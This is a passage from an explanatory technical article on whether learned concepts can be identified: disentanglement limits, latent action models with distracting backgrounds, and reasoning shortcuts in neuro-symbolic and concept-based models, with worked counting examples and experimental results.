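| 4 | Two whole shapes, and the third split by shade | 0.67 |
| 6 | One code for each shape and shade | 0 |

The codes produce the grouping a person would expect only when there are three of them. With two codes, merging crosses with circles raises the loss exactly as much as merging circles with squares, so the agent may lose the one distinction that matters for its reward. With four codes, one shape gets two, and which one is random.

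The outcome also depends on how many pixels shade and shape each change. If the 16 and the 4 are swapped, so that shade changes more pixels than shape does, two codes give the lowest possible reconstruction error when they separate light pictures from dark ones. Each code then covers equal numbers of crosses, circles and squares and contains no information about the reward.

#### Do real categories form natural clusters?

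Doors usually look more like other doors than like enemies, so an algorithm that groups similar images can sometimes find everyday categories without help. In Garnelo and colleagues' game, the types matched the shapes. Gomez and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. They write that a useful classifier can exist only if the tasks of interest have large clusters of states that respond to actions in similar ways, and they compare this to the innate expectations people seem to have about physical objects.

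However, clusters depend on how similarity is measured. The six pictures form three clusters by shape under one set of pixel differences and two clusters by shade under the other. An agent usually measures similarity between features that its network has learned, so the training loss has already influenced which images are close together. Marconato and colleagues warn that some concepts have no clear visual form or are too entangled with others to be grouped this way. When concepts do form natural clusters, the clusters can show which images belong together, but the code numbers assigned to them are still arbitrary.

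### What unlabelled data can and cannot identify

Statisticians call a property of a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. The numbering of codes is not identifiable, so researchers usually require only the rest of the model to be. They then ask whether a method trained only on images can recover the real factors behind them, such as an object's shape and position, with one learned variable for each. Such a representation is called disentangled.

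Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem shows that, for any two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many reversible transformations in which every new variable depends on every old one, yet the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones.

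For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Define u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and follow the standard bell curve, but each mixes z₁ with z₂. A generator that starts from u and v can recover z₁ and z₂, so it can draw the same images with the same frequencies as one that starts from z₁ and z₂. If z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its brightness, no collection of images can show whether the "real" factors are size and brightness or their mixtures.

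The theorem does not cover discrete codes directly, but they can have a similar problem. Suppose a door is present on half of all screens and an enemy, independently, on half. An encoder could use one bit for "door" and another for "enemy", or one bit for "door" and another for "exactly one of the two is present". The second coding also loses no information, and its bits are also independent and true half of the time, but one of them is entangled. Of the 24 ways to assign the four possible screens to the four two-bit codes, 8 only swap or invert the two original bits, and the other 16 mix them.

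An assumption about the data can sometimes exclude the mixtures. If a door and an enemy each appeared on only 10% of screens, independently of each other, the mixed bit would be true on 18% of them and would be correlated with the door bit. A loss that rewarded independent bits would then favour the unmixed coding. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have such structure. They conclude that a method needs built-in preferences that happen to suit the data, and that researchers should state these preferences.

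They also tested whether existing methods had suitable built-in biases in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each pairing of method and data. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data. So a researcher who gets a clean, readable set of variables in one run has little reason to expect one in the next. However, all six methods learned continuous variables from still images, while an agent can also use the order of events and its own actions.

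#### Time and actions as extra evidence

Researchers who study latent actions try to recover a player's or robot's actions from video alone. One network takes two consecutive frames and outputs a code for the change between them. Another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. A small code cannot contain the whole second frame, so ideally it contains only the action.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, shows that even the role of a code can change from state to state when every prediction is perfect. Code 1 may stand for "left" in one state and "right" in another, with code 2 the other way round. The predicting network also receives the current frame, so its prediction for each code can depend on the state. A person who labels code 1 "left" after watching the first state will misread it in the second.

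Lachapelle then proves that the best solution avoids these problems under certain conditions. The number of codes must be at least the number of actions, the training must penalise uncertainty about the code, and the outcome of an action must vary continuously with the state and involve no chance. There are three more conditions:

- Different actions always have different effects. This fails when an agent stands against a wall, where "go left" and "stay" produce the same next frame.
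- The states in which each action occurs form one connected region. A code cannot change smoothly from 1 to 2 without passing through uncertainty, which the training penalises, so its meaning has to stay the same throughout the region. Between two separate rooms, it could change.
- For any two actions, there are states in which both occur. If a driver brakes only at red lights and accelerates only at green ones, one code can serve for both actions, because the frame already shows which one follows.

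Under these conditions, each action gets its own code everywhere, but the theorem does not determine which code. Unlabelled video can therefore provide, at best, a correct grouping with arbitrary numbers. Commonly used vector quantisation lacks the continuity that the proof requires, and Lachapelle suspects that it can in principle produce codes that switch between meanings.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses a different kind of extra information, namely which demonstrator produced each pair of frames. If demonstrators act differently in the same situations, those differences can make the actions identifiable.

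These results also depend on actions being distinguishable from other causes of change. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version with linear networks and continuous codes. They found that if the changes between frames are uncorrelated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the agent's movements cause a variance of 1 in the frames, a moving background causes an unrelated variance of 9, and the code has room for one number. The code will track the background, because that leaves an error of only 1, whereas encoding the agent's action would leave an error of 9.

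Zhang and colleagues also found a continuous version of the relabelling argument. The code can include any multiple α of the current frame o if the predicting network uses (1 − α)o instead of o. The two parts add up to the same prediction for every α, so the loss does not determine how much of the current frame the code contains.

### Latent actions with distracting backgrounds

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the background moves in four simulated tasks where a body such as a cheetah or a humanoid has to run, hop or walk. They collected 5,000 recorded attempts for each task, with 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. They ran every experiment with three random starting points.

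To measure how well the latent actions matched the real ones, they trained a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict the real action from the latent one. The standard method, LAPO, did badly with distractors. Nikulin and colleagues improved the probe's results eightfold with four changes:

- The network that infers actions compared frames up to ten steps apart.
- The latent action grew from 128 numbers to 8,192.
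- The system no longer had to predict the next frame pixel by pixel.
- Training included randomly shifted and rotated images.

Nikulin and colleagues reasoned that since the method cannot distinguish the agent's movements from noise, the best it can do is record every change in a larger latent action, with the real action somewhere among the rest. The probe can then find the action, but a policy that has to imitate all 8,192 numbers mostly learns to imitate changes in the background. Performance on the tasks at most doubled, and was only slightly better than that of a network trained directly on the few recordings with known actions.

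Labels made a much bigger difference. When Nikulin and colleagues supplied the real actions for about 2.5% of the data while the latent actions were being learned, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average. The score reached 0.44, where 1 is the score of a network trained to imitate the real actions in the full dataset. LAPO and the improved version without this supervision had the same labels but used them only afterwards, to translate latent actions into real ones, so the gain came from using the labels while the grouping was still forming.

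Removing the quantisation step, which makes the latent actions discrete, greatly improved them when there were no distractors and made almost no difference when there were. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on information may encourage the network to encode noise, because noise can explain more of the change between frames. The real actions in these tasks were continuous, which a short list of codes suits poorly, so this is not a fair test of codes in general. They also chose their settings using the real actions, which people working with unlabelled video don't have, so their results for the unlabelled methods are probably optimistic.

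A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage over a system that watches videos, because it knows which actions it took. Nikulin and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dipendra Misra and others, who found that when background noise is correlated over time, learning the controllable part of a scene from video can take exponentially more data than learning it from recordings with actions. Their own experiment also favoured learning with actions. They trained decoders to redraw the original frames from what each network had learned. The decoders could also redraw the background videos from the latent-action networks, even when training had included some labels. They recovered neither the background nor the colour of the body from a network trained to predict the real actions across several steps.

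## Reasoning shortcuts when the rules are given

The agents described so far learn codes that nobody has named. In many neuro-symbolic systems, designers instead fix the rules and name the concepts beforehand, and the system learns only the concept extractor. The training data pair each image with a final label, such as "stop" or a sum, but usually don't include concept labels because these are expensive to collect.

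Handwritten rules do not always settle what each concept means. A rule, unlike a learned layer, cannot adapt when codes change places, so a wrongly grounded concept often leads to a wrong label. In a reasoning shortcut, however, wrongly grounded concepts still give the right labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a concept extractor that fits the training labels as well as any extractor could but does not match the true concepts. This excludes undertrained networks, which still make label errors that more training can correct, whereas a shortcut leaves no error for training to reduce.

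### Why correct labels allow wrong concepts

Let f*(x) be the true concepts in an input x, f(x) the concepts that the extractor outputs, and β the rules, which turn concepts into a label. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues show that the extractor fits the labels perfectly if and only if

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every training input x.

The rules must give the same label for the learned concepts as for the true ones. The correct extractor meets this condition. If the rules give every combination of concepts its own label, it is the only extractor that does, because each label identifies the concepts. But if the rules give two combinations the same label, an extractor can output one in place of the other. The loss depends only on the labels, so it is the same either way, even with unlimited data.

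### Two sums with sixty solutions

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums. The training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. The network reads each image separately and outputs a digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule adds the two digits.

The network can read the images of 4 and 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives 10 pairs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. It can read the images of 3 and 2 as any two digits that add up to 5, which gives 6 pairs. The choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit the data. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts. For example, the network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It would then calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, and get both labels right.

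In 35 of the 59 shortcuts, including this one, the four digits still get four different values, so the network has only renamed them. In the other 24, at least two digits share a value, which is concept collapse. Renaming is harmless for codes without a predefined meaning, but here the addition rule treats the value 3 as the number three. Given a 4 and a 3, this network assigns them the values 3 and 1 and outputs 4 instead of 7.

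Two more examples remove all the shortcuts. If two 5s have the label 10, the network must read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. This still leaves the 6 ways of reading 3 and 2. If a 5 and a 3 have the label 8, the network must also read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The rule for the self-driving car is "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The label is "go" when neither is present and "stop" for the other three combinations. A network can therefore switch on its "red light" variable for pedestrians as well as red lights and still get every label right. More data does not prevent this, even if the training images cover all four combinations.

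Suppose this car stops for a pedestrian on a street without traffic lights. The action is correct, but the car's explanation is that there is a red light. Someone who trusted this explanation would look for a fault in the camera or conclude that the car ignores pedestrians.

The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same extractor in an autonomous ambulance, with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, even though the new rule is reasonable and the car never made a mistake under the old one. According to the survey, the shortcut does no harm if people only need the original stop decisions.

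Marconato and colleagues also tested a realistic version of the task, BDD-OIA, which has real driving scenes, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They used DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. They measured its results with the F1 score (out of 100), which penalises both false alarms and misses. Trained on the actions alone, the model scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5, so the images contained information about the concepts that the first model had not used. For some actions, the first model gave the same output for every real combination of concepts. However, its action score was far from perfect, so the formal definition of a shortcut applies only loosely here, and some of the errors may be ordinary failures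 of perception.

### Counting the shortcuts

It is possible to count a task's shortcuts without training a network. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(g) be the combination that the extractor outputs when the truth is g. For the correct extractor, α(g) = g. A shortcut is deterministic if it always reads the same true combination in the same way. According to a theorem of Marconato and colleagues, which the survey restates with the correct map subtracted, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

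Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1.

The sum runs over every map α that the extractor can learn, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So the formula counts the ways of reading the concepts that give the right label for every combination in the training data, then subtracts one for the correct reading. It assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The first assumption fails if, for example, a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

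The solutions are easy to count when the training data include every combination and the extractor can learn any map. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) points out that each combination can then be read as any combination with the same label, including itself. If n combinations share a label, there are nⁿ ways to read them, and the total number of solutions is the product of these numbers over all labels. In the driving rule, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 solutions, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

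The table applies this to four small tasks in which each concept C is 0 or 1. The last column counts only the shortcuts that never map two combinations to the same one, so n! replaces nⁿ in the count.

| Rule for the label | Combinations per label | Shortcuts | Shortcuts without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C₁ + C₂ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C₁ or C₂ | 1, 3 | 26 | 5 |
| Whether C₁ and C₂ differ | 2, 2 | 15 | 3 |
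| Whether an odd number of C₁, C₂, C₃ are 1 (parity) | 4, 4 | 65,535 | 575 |

A network may also be uncertain between several readings. Suppose it gives probability ½ to reading a 4 and a 5 correctly and ½ to reading them as 3 and 6. Both readings add up to 9, so the network gives the label 9 probability 1, which is a perfect fit. Any other split between the two readings would fit equally well. Some systems cannot represent such a mixture because they treat the two digits as independent. They would also give probability ¼ each to the pairs (4, 6) and (3, 5), and the probability of 9 would fall to ½. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, Marconato and colleagues report that a count of zero also excludes every uncertain shortcut, under the same assumptions.

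### What the number of shortcuts depends on

The formula depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the condition a solution must satisfy, and the set of maps the extractor can learn.

The first two rows of the table show the effect of the rules. Both tasks have the same two concepts and four combinations. The rule 2C₁ + C₂ gives each combination its own label, from 0 to 3, so the label identifies the combination. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives three of the combinations the same label, and this alone creates 26 shortcuts.

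Data coverage matters because each new combination of digits adds a condition that a wrong reading must satisfy. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. With only these pairs, a network can swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. For example, reading a 4 as 5 and an 8 as 7 still gives 12. Besides DeepProbLog, the researchers tested Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which allow statements to be partly true. All three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits.

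The training objective sets the condition that a solution must satisfy. With labels alone, the network in the digit example could read both 2 and 5 as 4, 3 as 1, and 4 as 5. Requiring it to also reconstruct the images perfectly from its concepts would rule out this shortcut and the other 23 that merge digits. The 35 that only rename digits would remain, since the decoder can adapt to the new values. Marconato, Teso and Passerini saw the same limit in an experiment on three-bit parity, where a network trained with a reconstruction loss reproduced its input and predicted the labels but still learned the wrong concepts.

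The set of learnable maps depends on the architecture. The digit network processes each image separately, so what it learns about a 5 in one sum applies to every other sum. A network that takes both images together could assign the 5 a different value in each pair. For the four training sums, it would have 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 solutions, while the digit network has one.

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on digit addition with all 100 pairs, and on three-bit parity with all eight combinations. For each system and task, they trained new models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, all of these models learned shortcuts. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models did. When they changed the architecture so that each learned concept could depend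 on only one real concept, none of the models learned shortcuts on either task. But the systems in the experiment with even and odd digits already had this architecture and still learned shortcuts. An architecture that excludes every shortcut when the data are complete may therefore not be enough when combinations are missing.

The choice among the three systems matters less because they all apply the rules in the same way once the concepts are certain. According to the survey, they therefore share the same deterministic shortcuts.

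### How hard it is to check a task for shortcuts

Checking every map soon becomes impossible. Three yes-or-no concepts have 8 combinations and 8⁸ (about 17 million) maps between them, while four concepts have 16 combinations and 16¹⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) maps. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask whether a more efficient method could avoid this growth in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

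The task can be treated as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver must give each variable a value so that every constraint holds. The variables are the network's outputs, one for each kind of image, and the values are the concepts. In one example, the outputs n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ must take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, each exactly once, with n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others, including (0, 2, 1, 3), also satisfy the constraints, and each of these is a reasoning shortcut.

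A reasoning shortcut can rearrange three or more concepts even when no two can be swapped, so checking pairs is not enough. Suppose three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output after the first must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values in the intended solution (0, 1, 2) breaks a constraint, but rotating all three gives (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), which satisfy every constraint.

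Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a short piece of evidence can prove that the answer is "no". Here, that evidence is a single shortcut, because anyone can quickly check that it satisfies the constraints. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in this class, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns any logical formula into a task with exactly one shortcut for each way of making the formula true, so the task is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula can never be true. Counting the shortcuts is therefore as hard as counting the ways of making a formula true, which is the standard example of a #P-complete problem.

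These results assume that the constraints are explicit and that the analyst supplies an intended solution that satisfies them. They also assume that there are as many outputs as concepts and that each concept belongs to exactly one output. The last assumption rules out concept collapse, so it can hide shortcuts. In a benchmark task with the digits 0 to 4, Takemura and colleagues found no shortcuts under this assumption and two without it. A certificate that a task has no one-to-one shortcuts is therefore reliable only if something forces the network to use every value once.

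The hardness results also concern the worst case. A solver that stopped after 10,000 shortcuts took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. Under the one-to-one assumption, it found at most one shortcut in each of the four tasks with digits, 3,455 and 5,759 in two tasks with geometric shapes, and reached the limit in both driving tasks. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples for each of the shape and driving tasks. These few examples leave thousands of shortcuts possible, but the full training data could exclude many of them, so we cannot infer from the counts how many a driving system trained on all the data could learn.

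### Shortcuts based on spurious features

Machine learning researchers also use "shortcut" for a more familiar problem, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Marconato and colleagues give watermarks, background pixels and text on X-ray scans as examples. Like reasoning shortcuts, these features can give high accuracy in training but cause failures elsewhere.

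A spurious feature predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. If every X-ray from one hospital shows a disease and carries the hospital's stamp, a network may learn to detect the stamp, and scans of healthy patients with the same stamp would reveal the mistake. Reasoning shortcuts can arise even when no data are missing. In three-bit parity, the training data contain every possible case, but the labels still do not determine the concepts. Missing data can also cause reasoning shortcuts, as in the experiment with even and odd digits.

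The two problems can also affect different parts of the same system. Suppose a car detects red lights by looking for the brake lights of the car in front. It will stop at a green light when that car brakes, so new, correctly labelled images can reveal the fault without a change to the rule. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights gives the right answer for every image under the same rule, so someone has to check the concepts themselves or use them with a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

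## Reasoning shortcuts when the rules are learned too

A variable named "red light" is wrong if it responds to pedestrians, because its name and the handwritten rule determine what it should respond to. Code 17 has no predefined meaning, and the layers that take it as input adapt during training to whatever it represents, so it is not obvious how it could be wrong.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues answer this question for concept-based models. These are neural networks with a concept extractor and an inference layer that people can inspect, such as a table or a weighted sum. The networks they study learn both the concepts and the rule from images with a final label. They judge the learned concepts and rule as a pair, because a rule can make up for a change in the concepts. The pair is correct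 if renaming the concepts and their values turns it into the true concepts and rule. If no renaming does this but the pair still fits the training labels perfectly, it is a joint reasoning shortcut.

### Correct up to renaming

Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network outputs for them, β* the true rule and β the learned rule. Bortolotti and colleagues say that the network has the intended semantics if

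α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ relabels each concept's values separately without giving two values the same label. The learned rule must undo both changes and then apply the true rule.

One network in their experiments learned to add handwritten digits in this way. It gave the digit 4 the code 0, the digit 3 the code 1 and the digit 0 the code 7. Its learned table mapped codes 0 and 1 to the sum 7, which is correct because 4 + 3 = 7. After the researchers renumbered the codes, the table was ordinary addition. With a hand-coded addition rule, the same codes would have given 0 + 1 = 1 for the digits 4 and 3.

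A joint reasoning shortcut can affect only the rule. Suppose every training image with a pedestrian also contains a zebra crossing. A network might detect both correctly but learn to stop for the crossing, and it would then fail to stop for a pedestrian where there is no crossing.

The concepts and the rule can also both be wrong. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a network sees two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd. The training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. The network can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs, which are all correct. For an even–odd pair it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

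### Counting the solutions for two light switches

Every solution can be counted in a smaller example, which is not from their paper. A staircase light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. This rule is called "exclusive or", or XOR. A network sees photographs of the two switches and learns to predict whether the light is on. The photographs cover all four combinations, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the upstairs switch first and 1 for "up". The network describes each photograph with two bits of its own.

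A concept map assigns one of the four two-bit codes to each real combination, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. If the designers fix the rule "on if and only if the two bits differ", 16 of these maps fit all the labels. One is the correct map, and the other 15 are the shortcuts counted earlier for this rule.

If the network learns the rule too, it can attach either label to any code. The only requirement is that no code covers both a combination with the light on and one with the light off. There are two cases:

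- The two "off" combinations share a code. There are 4 choices for this code, and each "on" combination can have any of the other 3, which gives 4 × 3² = 36 maps.
- The two "off" combinations have different codes. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose them, and each "on" combination can have either of the 2 codes left, which gives 12 × 2² = 48 maps.

So 84 maps fit all the labels. In 4! = 24 of them, each combination has its own code, so no information is lost. Eight of these 24 only swap or invert the original bits, and the other 16 mix them, as with the earlier door and enemy bits. Bortolotti and colleagues' general formula for the number of correct solutions also gives 2! × 2! × 2! = 8.

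| Type of concept map | Rule fixed | Rule learned | Can labelled photographs recover the switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, including the original names | 4 | 8 | Yes, by matching single bits to single switches |
| Entanglement without loss of information | 0 | 16 | Yes, but only by looking up whole codes |
| Concept collapse | 12 | 60 | No |
| Total | 16 | 84 | |

Three of the four renamings under the fixed rule are shortcuts, because the designers named the bits in advance and these three attach the names to the wrong things, but none of the eight renamings under a learned rule is a shortcut.

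Bortolotti and colleagues count pairs of maps and rules. A network that uses only two of the four codes fits four different rules, because the labels a rule gives to the two unused codes don't affect the predictions. Counted this way, the 84 maps form 168 pairs, and subtracting the 8 correct pairs leaves 160 joint reasoning shortcuts.

The same effect accounts for most of the extra shortcuts their paper reports when the rule is learned. For a small version of the odd-or-even task, their software counted 63 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 111,000 with the rule learned. The second number fell to about 127 when they treated rules that differ only on unused codes as the same. In the largest version they counted, learning the rule raised the number from about 262,000 to about 5 × 10²⁰, but to only 4.2 million without these duplicates. Learning the rule therefore still adds shortcuts after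 duplicates are removed, but far fewer than the full counts suggest.

### Renaming, entanglement and concept collapse

Suppose the network's first bit is 1 when the downstairs switch is down, and its second bit is 1 when the upstairs switch is up. This is a renaming, so someone with photographs of known switch positions can work out what each bit means by comparing it with each switch. If she already knows that the code is a renaming, two photographs that differ in exactly one switch are enough.

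In an entangled code, the first bit might show whether the upstairs switch is up, and the second whether the two switches differ. The code still determines both switches. For example, 11 means that the upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is different, and therefore down. But the second bit matches the downstairs switch in only two of the four combinations. In all 16 maps in this group, one bit follows a single switch, possibly inverted, and the other shows whether the switches match.

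She can still recover the positions with a table that lists the meaning of each complete code. The table has four rows for two switches, but would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for 20. If the code were only a renaming, she would need to identify just 20 bits. Bortolotti and colleagues write that without disentanglement, the link between learned and true concepts can be arbitrarily difficult to recover.

Entanglement can also make experiments on the network misleading. With the code above, the learned rule reads only the second bit, so flipping the first bit doesn't change the prediction. Flipping only the first bit gives the code for a photograph in which both switches have moved. A person who has labelled that bit "upstairs switch" might wrongly conclude that the upstairs switch has no effect on the light.

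In concept collapse, the network might use one code whenever the light is off and another whenever it is on. A person cannot use labelled photographs to recover the switch positions from these codes, because photographs with the upstairs switch up receive the same code as photographs with it down. The labels can still show that the network has merged different positions, and the person could then accurately name one code "the switches differ". Of the 60 maps with collapse, 12 use only two codes, as in this example. The other 48 use three, so they preserve the switch positions for only one state of the light. A code can also combine collapse with entanglement.

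In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe the same limit on matching codes to labelled examples after training. The method works if the network has only renamed the digits, for example by mapping every 4 to 8 while still giving each digit a different value. It fails if the network gives two digits the same value. They think a network is unlikely to learn a pure renaming by chance.

One common remedy is to make the network also rebuild the switch positions perfectly from its codes. In the switch example, this removes the 60 maps with collapse but leaves the 16 with entanglement. Another is to make the network process each switch separately and produce one bit for each, which allows only 4 × 4 = 16 possible maps. Four of these fit the labels under a learned rule, and all four are renamings. However, someone must know beforehand which part of the photograph contains which switch.

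### When the labels are enough

Bortolotti and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem for this setting. If a task has no deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts, every network that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, including networks that divide their probability between several readings of an image. Like the formula for counting shortcuts under a fixed rule, the theorem assumes that images determine their concepts and that concepts determine the label. It also assumes that when two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, any mixture of them gives its most likely label a lower probability than the more confident combination gives its own.

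The last assumption, called extremality, prevents a network from being uncertain about the concepts without becoming less certain of the label. Suppose one combination of concepts gives "on" with probability 1 and another gives "off" with probability 1. DeepProbLog satisfies the assumption because it assigns each label a probability of ½ when given an equal mixture of the two. An inference layer that still answered "on" with probability 1 would violate it.

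The theorem doesn't apply to the two-switch task, because that task has 160 shortcuts. It applies to adding two digits when the training data contain every pair and the same network reads each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues report that this task has no joint reasoning shortcuts, so a network trained on it can learn both the digits and addition, up to renaming.

### Experiments with learned rules

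Bortolotti and colleagues tested this prediction on four tasks. In two, the network saw handwritten digits and had to predict either their sum or whether the sum was odd. The third used a version of the Clevr dataset, which has computer-generated scenes of two to four objects with different shapes, colours, materials and sizes. Logical rules divided the scenes into three classes, one of which required a large cube and a large cylinder. The fourth was BDD-OIA, the driving task with 21 concepts.

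To avoid penalising a network for renaming concepts, they paired the learned concepts with the true ones using the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the total correlation between pairs. They then translated the true concepts into the network's coding, gave them to the learned rule and checked its answers. They also measured collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never uses.

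The table gives average scores over five runs for a concept bottleneck model (a standard concept-based model) trained without concept labels. Labels, concepts and rules have F1 scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For collapse, 0 is best.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Rule | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
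| Clevr | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The addition result agrees with the theorem. On the odd-or-even task, the network predicted most labels correctly but learned almost nothing that matched individual digits, and the rule it learned did little better than guessing. On BDD-OIA, the network did not fit the labels well, so ordinary learning errors may explain part of its low scores.

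On the odd-or-even task, Deep Symbolic Learning, a system that learns concepts together with a table of rules, had a collapse score of 0.80, which means that it used two of the ten digit values. Its concept accuracy was 20%. We would expect both results from a network that records only whether each digit is odd or even, since two codes, once matched to digits, can be right about at most two of the ten.

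Low collapse did not guarantee good concepts. The Self-Explainable Neural Network, which uses a reconstruction penalty, had a collapse score of only 0.01 on this task but a concept score of 0.49. The matching procedure allows only for renamed concepts, so a low concept score alone does not show whether information is missing or entangled.

Even on addition, success depended on how the network was trained. The concept bottleneck model's loss included a small extra term that encouraged it to spread its predictions over the available concepts. Without this term, the model still scored 0.98 on the labels, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem describes networks that fit the labels as well as possible, and a network that scores 0.98 may not do so.

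#### Remedies that stopped working

Enough concept labels can remove every shortcut when the rule is fixed, but when the network also learns the rule, getting the concepts right does not guarantee this. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this with the version of the odd-or-even task whose training data contain no even digit followed by an odd one, testing the concept bottleneck model on those missing pairs.

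| Extra supervision | Label score in training conditions | Label score on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

"Rule" supervision trains the inference layer directly on true concepts and their labels. Only combining both kinds of supervision worked, and even then the rule scored just 0.69 when tested separately on the missing pairs, with large differences between runs.

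They also tried three remedies that need no extra labels on the complete odd-or-even task. The first spreads predictions evenly over the concepts, the second requires the network to reconstruct the image, and the third, contrastive learning, trains it to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. None of these, alone or combined, improved the concept or rule scores beyond what concept labels achieved, though contrastive learning reduced collapse. Rule supervision also did not help, probably because this task has shortcuts even when the designers supply the correct rule. DeepProbLog, which had that rule from the start, scored 0.99 on labels and 0.43 on concepts.

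All these networks already processed each object or digit separately, except on BDD-OIA. Separate processing would be enough for the two switches, but it cannot stop a network from reducing a digit to odd or even. Bortolotti and colleagues also mention a concurrent proof by Navita Goyal and others that a concept bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels if its training favours sparse solutions.

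### How far the theory applies to agents

The agent of Umili and colleagues resembles a concept-based model because its value network and the unnamed symbols it takes as input are learned together. The network can therefore adapt to symbols that are renamed, entangled or merged, as long as they preserve the information needed to estimate values.

But the theory assumes a fixed correct label for every training image. An agent instead receives rewards that depend on its actions, and its policy affects which situations it encounters. Its value estimates also change during training, because each one depends on estimates for later states. A designer could treat the immediate reward for each state and action as a label, but this would cover only part of what the agent learns. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the agent as a whole.

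The assumption that each image determines its concepts can also fail in games. One frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving, so it does not determine whether the concept "the ball is approaching" applies. Adding earlier frames to the input may solve this problem, though not for objects that stay hidden.

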